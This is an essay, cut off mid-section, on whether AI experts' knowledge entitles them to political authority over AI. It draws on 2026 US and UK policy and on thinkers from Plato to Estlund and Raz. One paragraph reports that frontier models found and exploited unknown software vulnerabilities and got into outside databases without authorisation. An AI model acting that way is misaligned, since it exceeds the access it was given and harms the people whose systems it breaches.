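# Expert Knowledge and Political Authority over AI

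## What experts claim when they ask for power over AI

People who build or study artificial intelligence understand it better than most voters and officials do, and some conclude that they should also decide how to govern it. The idea that those who know should rule is at least as old as Plato's philosopher-kings. The issue is pressing for AI because a few companies build the most capable systems and hold much of the knowledge about them.

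Suppose an AI company has finished a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In tests, the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, and therefore also at finding the holes that defenders need to patch. The company wants to release it next month, and someone has to decide whether to allow that.

### Who decides today

In the United States, the company that develops an AI model mostly decides whether to release it, delay it or keep it in-house, and needs no federal licence. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms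 as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to go further and plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, with no government oversight.

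Executive officials can ask for early access to AI models. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the models that cross a threshold, and developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. When officials finished the testing framework that August, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stressed that the labs were free to decline.

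In practice, officials have gone further than that, so the text of the order is a poor guide to how much say the White House has. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) briefly mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. By October the administration had still not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system. Trump has also pushed in the opposite direction. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts his threat to use criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow down.

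Legislators can write binding rules, and some states have. California's SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment). Congress has mostly produced drafts, with dozens of AI bills introduced by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it became law, that draft would change the answer to the question about next month's release.

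A safety institute can test only what companies hand over. The clearest case is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body whose access to models proved insecure in autumn 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with it, but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain could make testing compulsory, but its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected that in December because the country might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

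The public can vote for legislators and answer pollsters but has no direct say over any particular release. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards are put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These results show majority support for rules, but they don't show whom the respondents would trust to write them.

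Many of the people who know most about frontier models already work at the companies that decide whether to release them. But when no law stops a company from releasing a model, it is free to do so because it owns the model. Its leaders would have that freedom even if they understood nothing about AI. The argument from expertise has to show why knowledge itself should settle who decides.

### Four terms and three jobs

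Technocracy is government in which experts hold decision-making power because of their technical knowledge. A country governed by elected engineers is not necessarily a technocracy, because the engineers hold power through votes. Epistocracy is the broader term for any system that gives more political power to people who know more, whatever the kind of knowledge. For example, a country that gave a second vote to everyone who passed a history exam would be an epistocracy, even if it had no technical experts.

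Political authority is a right to make decisions that bind others, whether or not they find the reasons convincing. A health officer with the power to quarantine a patient has authority over him, but a doctor who talks him into staying at home does not.

Legitimacy is what makes it permissible for someone to exercise political power over others. In *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Jańczuk (2026) uses the political theorist Stefan Rummens's formulation of the technocratic view, that a political decision is legitimate to the extent that experts make it on the basis of their expert knowledge of the common good. This view abandons the democratic ideas that power comes from popular selection and that citizens work out together what the common good is. Instead, a narrower group defines the common good from its own experience and expertise.

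Technocracy in this sense is a claim about who may rule. It is distinct from the "technocratic mentality" that often accompanies it, which Robert Putnam described in 1977. In Jańczuk's summary, people with this mentality distrust politicians, believe that most conflict comes from misinformation and that rational analysis would resolve it, and rank progress and productivity above social justice. Putnam noted that such technocrats exist on both the left and the right. Someone could have none of these attitudes and still think that AI scientists should decide about AI.

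Short of ruling, there are two other jobs an expert might do, and arguments about AI slide between them all the time.

An adviser supplies knowledge and leaves the decision to someone else. In the case of the hacking model, a security researcher tests the model and reports that it got into nine of ten mock company networks. Officials or executives then decide what to do.

A decision-maker within a mandate has a limited task and the powers that a law gives for it. Giving an expert body a decision to make is called delegation, as distinct from asking for its advice and then deciding. The NSA director's role under the executive order is roughly of this kind, though it rests on a presidential order instead of a statute. The director decides which models count as "covered", and the formal effect of this designation is narrow, since it only marks the models that participating developers are asked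 to share early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complains that the director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. That complaint is about the design of the mandate. The director still has far less power than a ruler, and a president can revoke the order, as Trump did with his predecessor's main order on AI.

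A ruler decides which dangers count, how much danger is too much, and whether to release the model, and answers to nobody who can reverse the decision.

If the security researcher had correctly predicted in 95 of her last 100 cases whether a model could break into a given kind of network, a government would be foolish not to ask her about the next one. Her record would also count in her favor for the job of designating dangerous models under a mandate, though it would matter too whether she follows rules and who checks her work. But even a perfect record would be irrelevant to whether she should rule. A ruler would have to decide whether better patches for banks this year are worth more break-ins at hospitals, and none of her predictions were about that.

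Real statements by AI leaders raise the same difficulty. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "some bad things happening" is worth accepting for what AI offers and for leaving people free to use it. Austin quotes this remark to object that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman presumably knows a great deal about the likely harms and benefits. But his claim that the benefits justify the harms is a value judgement about what matters or how much risk is acceptable, which facts alone cannot settle.

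### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for giving AI experts power goes like this:

1. AI policy has better and worse answers.
2. People who understand AI know those answers better than other people do.
3. Others can identify the people who understand AI.
4. Those people would use power for the common good.
5. So they are entitled to power over AI.

The first step is that questions about governing AI have right answers. Otherwise, governing AI would be a matter of preference, like a group of friends choosing a restaurant. The second is that experts are right more often than other people. The third is that the public can recognise who has this knowledge. If it can't, it would have to pick between rival claimants, some of them frauds or simply wrong. The fourth is that experts would act on what they know for everyone's benefit, which is a separate claim because someone may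 know what would be good for everyone and do something else. These four steps describe what people know, what others can tell about them and how they would behave, whereas the conclusion is that experts have a right to power.

People rarely defend all five steps at once, so it helps to ask which ones a given proposal needs. SB 53's "trust but verify" approach relies on something like the second step, because it leaves the design of safety practices to companies on the ground that they hold much of the relevant expertise. It does not rely on the fourth, which is why government bodies do the verifying. The companies' planned standards authority needs more of the argument. Austin thinks FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Without that oversight, outsiders would have to rely much more on the good motives of the people inside.

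There are good reasons to take the full argument seriously, and the plainest is that the subject is hard. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do with which tools, and on whether the tests measured the right thing, and very little of this is visible to someone who just uses the product. A parallel comes from Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*: in 2008 few British MPs understood the financial derivatives that brought down the economy, and neither did regulators or bank boards. The expertise was almost all inside the firms. (Those were also the firms that were spiralling out of control, so the parallel is not altogether comforting for the technocrat.)

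AI also changes quickly. According to Ziosi, in the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without authorisation. Policymakers had been treating such risks as hypothetical. The report says they face an "evidence dilemma", because they may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A technocrat will answer that the people who follow the field every day are most likely to judge correctly when to act.

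The harm a mistake could do also strengthens the case for experts. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked share prospectus, as Basu reported, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The philosopher Fabienne Peter explains why such stakes matter in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*. Suppose that real expertise exists on some problem and that we can trust some authority to act on it. There may still be moral or practical reasons to decide democratically, such as that people comply more readily with decisions they had a part in. But Peter writes that the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the less weight those reasons are likely to deserve. Peter ends up defending democracy for the many complex questions on which experts themselves disagree, so this concession to experts is large but conditional.

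The last reason is that legislators often seem not to understand what they are supposed to oversee. Rusbridger, a journalist, gives several examples from Congress. In 2006 a senator with a leading role in internet policy described the internet as "a series of tubes". In 2018 another senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business without charging its users, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. That year a congressman also pressed the head of Google about the behaviour of an iPhone, which Apple makes. These anecdotes are about the internet and social media, they were chosen because they are funny, and none of the politicians admitted to a lack of understanding. They don't show how much a legislature knows with the help of its staff and researchers, but they make it hard to assume that elected members will follow a technical dispute about a frontier model unaided.

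### The rival claim

Another view is that governing AI does take a great deal of expertise, but that this expertise belongs in institutions and a shared culture rather than in individuals. That means test procedures that outlast the people who wrote them, records of past failures, professions with their own standards, and the habit of letting outsiders look for mistakes.

To judge the hacking model well, somebody has to know how to build the test, what went wrong with earlier models, which hospitals run old software and how quickly banks can install a patch. No one person knows all of that, and the cleverest researcher in the field may know only how to build the test. Institutional arrangements bring this knowledge together, such as a duty to report incidents or a rule that whoever sets a standard does not also certify who has met it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar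 arrangement for the executive order, in which outside research centres would assess the NSA's evaluation standards while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. The proposal would be worth having even under a brilliant NSA director.

Someone who holds this view can agree that AI policy has better and worse answers. They start to disagree at the second step, over the phrase "people who understand AI". In their view, each of these people has only part of the knowledge required for the decision, and no group has members who individually know enough to be given the power.

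## Older proposals for rule by those who know

The five-step argument for giving AI experts power leaves open most of the questions anyone would have to answer to set up such a government, including which knowledge counts, who picks the people who have it, what those people may decide, and who can stop them. Earlier advocates of expert rule answered these questions, often in surprising detail.

### Plato's philosopher-rulers

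The best-known argument for expert rule in Plato's *Republic*, written in Athens around 375 BC, is a story about a ship. Socrates, the main speaker, describes a captain who is bigger and stronger than his crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and a poor navigator. His sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach steering. They drug the captain, seize the ship and help themselves to the stores. One man has studied the stars and the winds, but the sailors call him useless. On the usual reading, the captain is the people, the sailors are politicians and the star-gazer is the philosopher.

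The story has an obvious problem, since a pilot knows how to reach a port but someone else normally chooses it. Unlike nearly everyone who came after him, Plato answers that philosophers know the destination too. He thinks they grasp what justice and goodness are and use that knowledge to frame the city's laws. He doesn't need to separate technical questions from value judgements, because his rulers are experts in both. Anyone who doubts that such knowledge exists, or that a particular person has it, still has no reason to let experts choose the city's goals.

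In the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's 1930 translation), Plato describes selecting rulers through a long series of tests that begins in childhood. Examiners watch whether a child can be tricked or argued out of the belief that he must do what is best for the city. They put him through toil and pain, then through frights and pleasures, the way trainers lead colts up to loud noises to see if they bolt. Later in the book, Plato adds five years of philosophy and fifteen years in military and other offices, where candidates are tested to see if they stand firm against temptation. The survivors who have excelled at everything become rulers only at fifty.

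The philosophers' power has no legal limit. They may even lie for the city's good, and Plato suggests a founding myth in which God mixed gold into the rulers, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually inherit their parents' metal, but a ruler must send a brass son to work among the craftsmen, and a craftsman's golden child must join the rulers.

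Plato relies on education to keep the guardians from abusing their power and, if education fails, on poverty. The guardians may own nothing beyond necessities. They eat together, live in houses that anyone may enter, and receive a yearly allowance that leaves nothing over. They may not even be under the same roof as gold or silver. Plato argues that guardians with land and money of their own would become the citizens' masters and enemies, like sheepdogs that turn on the flock. Another speaker, Adeimantus, objects that the guardians don't sound very happy, and Socrates replies that the aim is the happiness of the whole city.

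Adeimantus also objects that people who debate with Socrates feel like weak draughts players boxed in by a better one. They have no move left, but they still think they are right. They can also see that most lifelong philosophers are odd or wicked and that the best are useless. Socrates agrees with all of this. He blames the uselessness on cities that refuse to use philosophers, and the wickedness on friends and fellow citizens, who flatter gifted young people to get hold of the power they will one day have.

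### Bacon's researchers and their secrets

Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, the year after his death, describes an island with a research foundation called Salomon's House, where fellows seek knowledge through experiments. They have caves, towers, furnaces, gardens and zoos, and they test poisons and medicines on animals to learn what might help people. Twelve fellows sail abroad under false nationalities to bring back books and experiments. The other twenty-four work in groups of three, each with its own job, such as collecting results, trying new experiments or turning findings into general principles. Novices and apprentices can presumably become fellows, but Bacon never explains who promotes them.

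The fellows don't govern the island. They do hold meetings to decide which of their inventions to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state and keep others even from the state. They also tour the cities to announce useful inventions, forecast plagues and floods, and advise people on how to prepare. Within the house, a fellow who passes off a natural effect as a marvel faces a fine and disgrace. Nobody outside it can demand to see what the fellows have hidden. (Bacon had himself lost the office of Lord Chancellor for taking bribes, so he can't have thought that high position keeps people honest.)

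There is a case for the secrecy. Publishing a discovery that could kill a great many people is a bad idea, and telling a government about it may be too, as some of the scientists who worked on atomic energy came to feel. But being skilled at making discoveries does not qualify the fellows to judge whether a king can be trusted with one.

### Saint-Simon's chambers and Mill's extra votes

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman, first proposed a government of genius in *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva* (1803). Under his plan, anyone could pay into a fund at Newton's tomb and nominate three mathematicians, three physicists, three chemists and so on, for a total of twenty-one people who would form humanity's spiritual leadership. The plan is oddly democratic, and it assumes that ordinary subscribers can tell a good mathematician from a bad one.

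By 1819 Saint-Simon had a more worldly plan. In the periodical *L'Organisateur* he wrote that if France lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and producers, it would become a corpse. If it instead lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and great landowners, he wrote, the French would be sad, because they are kind, but nothing would stop working. The authorities prosecuted him for this. He proposed a parliament of three chambers. Engineers and artists in a chamber of invention would plan public works, scientists in a chamber of examination would review the plans, and leading industrialists in a chamber of execution would carry them out. The industrialists alone would set taxes, and they would draw no salary because they would all be rich. Each chamber could obstruct the others, which provided a check, but the wealthy would decide which of the experts' proposals to fund.

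John Stuart Mill wanted to keep elections but give better-educated people extra votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that nearly every adult, including women, should have a say, but not necessarily an equal one. He excluded people who could not read, write and do simple sums, and those who paid no taxes or lived on poor relief. In a pamphlet two years earlier, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor, clergyman or artist.

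Mill knew that occupation is a crude measure of judgement, and he wanted examinations through which a poor man could earn the same extra votes. He thought the educated should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else as a class, because they would then pass laws for their own benefit, as he feared the uneducated would. His scheme is an epistocracy but not a technocracy, and modern defenders of epistocracy still borrow from it. It would do little for AI experts, because a machine-learning researcher would get about as many votes on AI policy as other professionals, such as clergy.

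### The engineers

William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer, usually gets the credit for the word "technocracy", which he used in 1919. Jańczuk quotes his definition, in which science, technology and skill are "coordinated in National Industrial Management". Smyth saw scientists and engineers as servants through whom the people would rule, rather than as rulers themselves.

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that modern industry had become one interlocking machine that only technicians understood. Yet absentee owners controlled it, and they deliberately held down output to keep prices up. Veblen proposed a "soviet of technicians", in which engineers who knew about resources, transport and distribution would direct production to meet the country's material needs. They would take over by going on strike, since a few thousand of them could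 bring industry to a halt. The only real check in the plan is that they would need the public's tolerance and the active support of skilled workers. Veblen saw no immediate threat to the owners, however, because he thought engineers were docile and content with their pay.

Howard Scott turned the idea into a movement during the Great Depression. His organisation, Technocracy Inc., wanted to replace money with energy certificates. In Jańczuk's account, each citizen would receive certificates and spend them on goods priced by the energy used to make them. The plan would understandably appeal to an engineer, because energy can be measured and prices would not have to be negotiated. But people who knew how much energy a hospital and a stadium each required would still need some other way to decide which to build.

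The movement's handbook, the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), divided the economy by function. In each branch, colleagues would nominate candidates for a post and superiors would choose among them. About a hundred directors at the top would pick one of their own to run North America, and two-thirds of them could remove him. The general public had no part in these decisions. Jańczuk attributes the movement's failure to its special salute, insignia and military manner, which looked too much like fascism. Newspapers had also hurt the movement by discrediting the engineering credentials of its leader, Scott, which his followers had failed to verify.

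| Design | Knowledge that counts | Route to power | Powers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato, *Republic* | Philosophy, including knowledge of the good | Tests from childhood, the top at fifty | Everything | Education, a ban on property |
| Bacon | Experimental science | Probably apprenticeship | Choosing which discoveries to reveal | Oath of secrecy, fines for deceit |
| Saint-Simon, 1819 | Engineering, science, art, industry | Eminence in one's field | Public works and taxes | Three chambers that can block one another |
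| Mill | General education | Occupation or examination | Extra votes | Everyone else's votes |
| Veblen | How industry works | A strike by technicians | Directing production | Public tolerance, workers' support |
| Technocracy Inc. | Technical skill in a branch of the economy | Colleagues nominate, superiors appoint | Directing the whole economy | Fellow directors can remove the head |

### Makers and users

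In his analogy of the ship, Plato would probably have compared people who build AI to shipbuilders, though they may be tempted to see themselves as the pilot.

In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato argues that only the horseman really knows whether a bridle is good, because he understands its use and the smith and leather-worker who made it do not. Likewise, a flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and which kind to make, and the maker does as he says. Plato reasons that the goodness of any tool lies in the use for which it was made, so the user has knowledge of its goodness, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets by listening to the user. In the *Cratylus*, a dialogue about names, Plato applies the point to ships, saying that a carpenter who makes a rudder should work under the steersman's supervision (Harold Fowler's 1926 translation).

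If that is right, knowing how to build a frontier model doesn't entitle anyone to rule, and it isn't even enough to judge whether the model is any good. With the hacking model, the bank that wants to patch its network knows things about what makes a tool useful that the developer does not.

The comparison is limited because a flute has a settled use before anyone carves it, whereas companies train general-purpose models first and often learn afterwards what they can do. The developer's own testers may be the first to discover that a model can break into a network, well before any bank has used it. Shorey notes that the poet Coleridge also doubted the general principle, because a groom knows more about horses than his master does. The argument also gives ordinary users less authority than it seems to, because the chain of supervision in the *Cratylus* ends with the dialectician, the person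 skilled at asking and answering questions, who oversees the lawgiver. Plato takes authority from the maker to give it to the philosopher. Neither dialogue offers much to people who neither made nor used the model, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with it.

In what they know, AI experts are closest to Veblen's engineers. They understand a complicated technical system on which other people depend, and in principle they could stop it by walking out. But Veblen wanted engineers to throw out owners who were holding production back, whereas some of the leading engineers at AI companies are owners, and the usual complaint is that they are going too fast. AI experts are not much like Plato's philosophers, because few of them claim to know what is good for everyone, and the leaders of AI companies own much more than Plato's guardians were allowed to.

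The actual power of AI companies most resembles that of the fellows of Salomon's House in Bacon's *New Atlantis*. The companies study what their models can do, decide which ones to release, and largely decide what to tell the government, as Britain's AI Security Institute learned when it faced losing access to new models. But Bacon's fellows had no investors or competitors, so they could keep a discovery secret forever without losing business. An AI company that keeps a model secret gives up revenue and may see a rival release something similar a few months later, so its decisions about secrecy are harder to trust than the fellows' were.

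### Design as a kind of lawmaking

All these schemes treat political power as something experts do not yet have. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in "Techne and Politeia" (1983) that builders of large technical systems already exercise some. The title joins the Greek words for a practical art and for a constitution. Plato considered statecraft a craft, and in the *Laws* he compared himself to a shipwright laying down a keel. Winner reversed the comparison by likening a society's technical systems to a constitution. In his view, they fix who can give orders to whom, how large organisations grow and which ways of living remain practical, although nobody voted on them.

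In *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later*, Lippard quotes Winner's list of five political effects of technical systems. Communication and transport technologies let a few centres control events far away. New devices increase the size at which organisations work best. Technical systems produce their own hierarchies. Large centralised systems crowd out other ways of doing things. Finally, big technical organisations gain power over the politics that is supposed to control them. This includes capture, in which a regulator or adviser comes to serve the industry it oversees.

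Ordinary regulation can miss these effects. Winner's colleagues had studied electronic funds transfer and expected it to shift power from small banks to large national and international ones. Governments accept that they may restrict a technology if it endangers health, exhausts a vital resource, damages the environment, threatens wild species or puts extreme strain on society. A change in which banks are powerful meets none of these conditions. Winner joked that his colleagues should try to show that electronic funds transfer causes cancer in laboratory animals. Similarly, a safety test for AI models can measure how well a model breaks into networks, but it will not show whether half the country's hospitals have come to depend on one supplier.

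Looking back in the age of Google and Facebook, Lippard found a mixed record. The internet made it much easier for small, scattered groups to organise, which goes against the trend Winner described, but it also produced platforms with hundreds of millions of users and new ways to monitor them. The word "constitution" is also an exaggeration, since people can usually leave a product more easily than a country, and a company can change a product overnight. Winner's main point still holds despite these objections. If design already settles some political questions, AI experts would have political influence even if they were kept out of government. A technocrat might conclude that designers need to be wise, but Winner concluded that citizens should have a say in the design of important systems before anyone builds them, since afterwards it is often too late to change much.

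### Popper's question, and Plato's second city

Karl Popper thought that Plato had misdirected political philosophy by asking who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he pointed out that the question leads to answers like "the best" or "the wisest", which nobody can object to. But rulers are often mediocre or worse, and no method of selection reliably avoids this. So he proposed to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. On this view, elections are valuable mainly because they let people remove a government without bloodshed, and it matters less whether voters choose well. Of the six designs in the table, only Mill's gives the general public a regular way to remove a government.

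Applied to AI, Popper's question means judging a proposal by who could stop a reckless head of an AI company from releasing the hacking model, and how quickly, more than by whether the head is wise.

Plato's defenders can reply that he worried about this. He compared bad rulers to guard dogs that turn into wolves, and he banned the guardians from owning property to restrain them. Aristotle objected that the city would split into two hostile camps anyway. Shorey answers that Plato was the first to call attention to this danger, and that Aristotle assumes the precautions will fail. But Popper is right about the *Republic*, because the guardians enforce the precautions themselves. If they all decided to keep some gold, no one else in the city would have the standing to take it away.

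The *Laws* is a better defence. Plato wrote it in old age, and it describes a planned colony on Crete, Magnesia, where officials serve under written law. Plato argues that even people with full knowledge of the public good would be corrupted by unaccountable power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) explains. He says that a mind that could be trusted with such power would need no laws, but that hardly any such minds exist, so law is the second-best option. He also ranks Magnesia second to a best city, which many readers take to be the city of the *Republic*. The encyclopedia disputes this reading, because the best city in the *Laws* shares all property among all its people, whereas in the *Republic* the farmers and craftsmen keep theirs.

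Written law can hold knowledge that no living official has. In the *Statesman*, a late dialogue, Plato describes laws as the product of long experience and of advisers who persuaded the people to pass them. He therefore thinks that an official who ignores the laws without knowledge, out of self-interest or favouritism, does even more harm than rigid rules would. But he thinks rigid rules would also do a lot of harm, and warns that life would become unendurable if the law forbade inquiry.

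Magnesia has many officials who check one another. Thirty-seven guardians of the laws, all at least fifty years old, supervise other officials, hear difficult cases and help to revise the laws. Citizens elect 720 candidates for a council of 360, and a lottery decides which of them serve. The whole city elects auditors, who examine the officials and publish what they find. An official may appeal, and any citizen may accuse an auditor of corruption. Lawmakers must try to persuade as well as command, like a doctor who explains an illness to a free patient before prescribing anything.

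Plato's *Laws* places a council above or beside the state's other institutions and calls it an anchor for the whole state (in R. G. Bury's 1926 translation). It meets every day from dawn until sunrise. Its members include the ten oldest guardians of the laws, citizens who have won awards for merit, and travellers who have studied other countries' laws and passed a searching test on their return. Each brings a younger colleague aged thirty or more. The younger members watch what goes on in the city and report to the older ones, who do the reasoning. Together they study the purpose of the laws, astronomy, mathematics and the nature of virtue. The council is an early attempt to put political knowledge into an institution, which still has a member's younger colleague, the travellers' reports and the laws he helped to improve after he dies.

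How much power the council has is less clear. Near the end of the dialogue, Plato has his main speaker say that the city must be handed over to the council, and that its members must decide for themselves what authority they should have. Some scholars conclude that he has brought back the philosopher-kings. Others, following Glenn Morrow, think the council works mainly through informal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a position in between, in which the council has real political influence but far less than absolute power. This seems the most sensible reading, because absolute power for the council would make the elections and audits pointless. But a council that decides its own authority could become an absolute ruler, whatever Plato intended.

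Not everyone in Magnesia, the city of Plato's *Laws*, would benefit from its wisdom. Slaves and foreigners do the manual work and have no part in government. A citizen whose only offence is a sincere but mistaken belief about the gods goes to prison for at least five years, and council members visit him there to correct him. A second conviction means death. Someone must also write the laws. In Book IV, Plato expects reform to go fastest where a true lawgiver has the backing of rulers who are very powerful and very few, so even a city governed through institutions may have to start with a concentration of power.

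Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which need good soldiers as well as a good design. Plato saw the same difficulty with his audits of officials, which work only if the city can find auditors who are better than the officials. A government that wanted to audit AI companies would have a similar problem, because so many of the people qualified to do it work for those companies.

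## Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Suppose AI experts know better than anyone else how to govern AI. Other people would then have good reason to believe what the experts say about it. Whether they would also have to obey the experts is a separate question, and the last step of the argument for expert power depends on the answer.

Philosophers use the term "epistemic authority" for someone whose word is worth taking. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which requires that the authority know more than a particular person about a particular subject at a particular time, and that the person correctly believe this. A security researcher could be an epistemic authority for a minister who wonders whether a new model can break into hospital networks, but not for a colleague who ran the same tests. The definition includes no duty to obey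 her. The minister should probably believe her test results, but if she tells him he must therefore block the release, she needs a further reason why the decision is hers.

### Estlund's three claims

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Claims about what a society ought to do are, at least often, true or false.
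2. A relatively small number of people know these truths significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold political power.

Estlund calls the combination normative epistemic authoritarianism. Denying any one of the claims would stop the argument, and democrats have often denied the first. If votes only express what people want, they can't be mistaken, and experts have nothing to be right about. Estlund thinks this is a weak objection because the view of votes it relies on is very controversial, and anyone who thinks some politicians are wiser than others has already rejected that view.

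Socrates, as Estlund reads him, denied the second claim, because he thought that the wise should rule but that nobody was wise enough. That is also hard to believe. Readers would disagree about any wise people Estlund named to show that political wisdom is unequal, so he asks them to think of their own examples. He thinks this inequality is compatible with human equality, because people can deserve equal concern without being equally wise. The Federalist Papers, which defended the new American constitution, opposed term limits for senior judges on the grounds that few people had both the learning and the integrity for the job. So a democrat can admit that a company's head of testing knows far more about frontier models than most voters do.

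In 1993 Estlund was willing to grant the third claim as well. But anyone who wants to put the wise in power must also claim that enough other people can recognise them, and Estlund objected to this fourth claim. A driver can tell a good mechanic from a bad one because everyone agrees that a car should run smoothly. In politics people disagree about the goals, so they also disagree about who has succeeded. Estlund says that reasonable people will often fail to recognise wisdom, though he does not say that recognising it is impossible. He also says that rulers owe those who fail a justification they can accept. The wise might gain and keep office through force or lies, but that would not give those people such a justification.

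He later attacked the third claim directly. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing what a government should do does not settle who should run it. Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, gives a fair illustration of the fallacy in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). A nutritionist may know exactly which diet would be good for someone and still have no right to impose it.

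Estlund's two positions are compatible if knowledge counts in favour of giving a person power but isn't enough by itself. That seems right. It would be odd to ignore a security researcher's competence when filling a seat on a board that reviews AI models, but also odd to let her give orders without being appointed, just because she was better qualified than the board's members.

### Who has to accept the justification

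Estlund holds that nobody may rule others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes people who are crazy or vicious, but Estlund doesn't say exactly who remains. The test is whether qualified people could accept the justification, so a company can't escape a ruling it hates by refusing to agree.

Estlund applied this test in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that voters are systematically wrong about economics. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argued that "the experts decided" is a bad justification for enforcing a law because, even if economists or college graduates do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" sounds much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test nearly assumes that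 democracy is right.

Caplan's objection assumes that "qualified" means "already a democrat", but it doesn't have to. A nurse could accept everything a company's scientists say about what their model can do, have no particular love of elections, and still doubt that those scientists should decide how much danger her hospital should accept. The harder problem for Estlund is that majority rule may fail his test as well. Brennan thinks a perfectly reasonable person could object to living under the decisions of ignorant voters. Estlund answers that democracy has authority as long as it makes better decisions than chance would, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks political decisions should be much better than that. To his credit, he also applies the test to arguments for democracy. He rejects the use of jury theorems, mathematical results about when majorities get the right answer, because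 nobody can show all reasonable people that the average voter is reliable enough for the theorems to apply.

One reason to doubt an educated ruling group is that its members may share biases that nobody has noticed. Estlund first raised this worry, known as the demographic objection, against Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. He worries that whatever made people educated may also have given them blind spots, which could do more harm than their education does good. He does not consider it unjust in itself that the educated are mostly rich or mostly men. Statisticians can correct for those traits, but not for one that nobody has thought to measure. For example, AI researchers might have entered the field because they were unusually excited about technology, and so be unusually ready to accept its risks.

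In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan replies that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that the case against the others rests on questionable empirical assumptions. Adam Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), argues that the reasoning proves too much because it applies well beyond epistocracy. Elected legislators, for instance, are also an unusual group of people, and nobody has measured all of their blind spots either. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because voters can remove legislators whose blind spots become obvious. A patient whose hospital has just lost its records would want the same power over a ruling board of AI scientists.

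Even a group that always chose better might leave everyone worse off, because the available options can depend on who is choosing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, gives this as another reason why more expertise need not bring more authority, though he thinks Estlund's argument fails to block every kind of epistocracy. Suppose an expert board can only allow or forbid the release of the hacking model, because hospitals and software firms don't trust the board and ignore its requests. An elected government might be able to get every hospital to install a patch first. The board could choose the better of its two options and still get a worse result than ministers who chose less skillfully from three.

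### Raz and authority as a service

The best account of how expertise could give someone authority is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, authorities exist to serve the people they command. Normally, one person has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directives than by trying to work out for himself what to do. Her directive then replaces his own weighing of those reasons. For example, a driver is meant to follow a police officer's signal at a junction instead of treating it as one more opinion about when to go.

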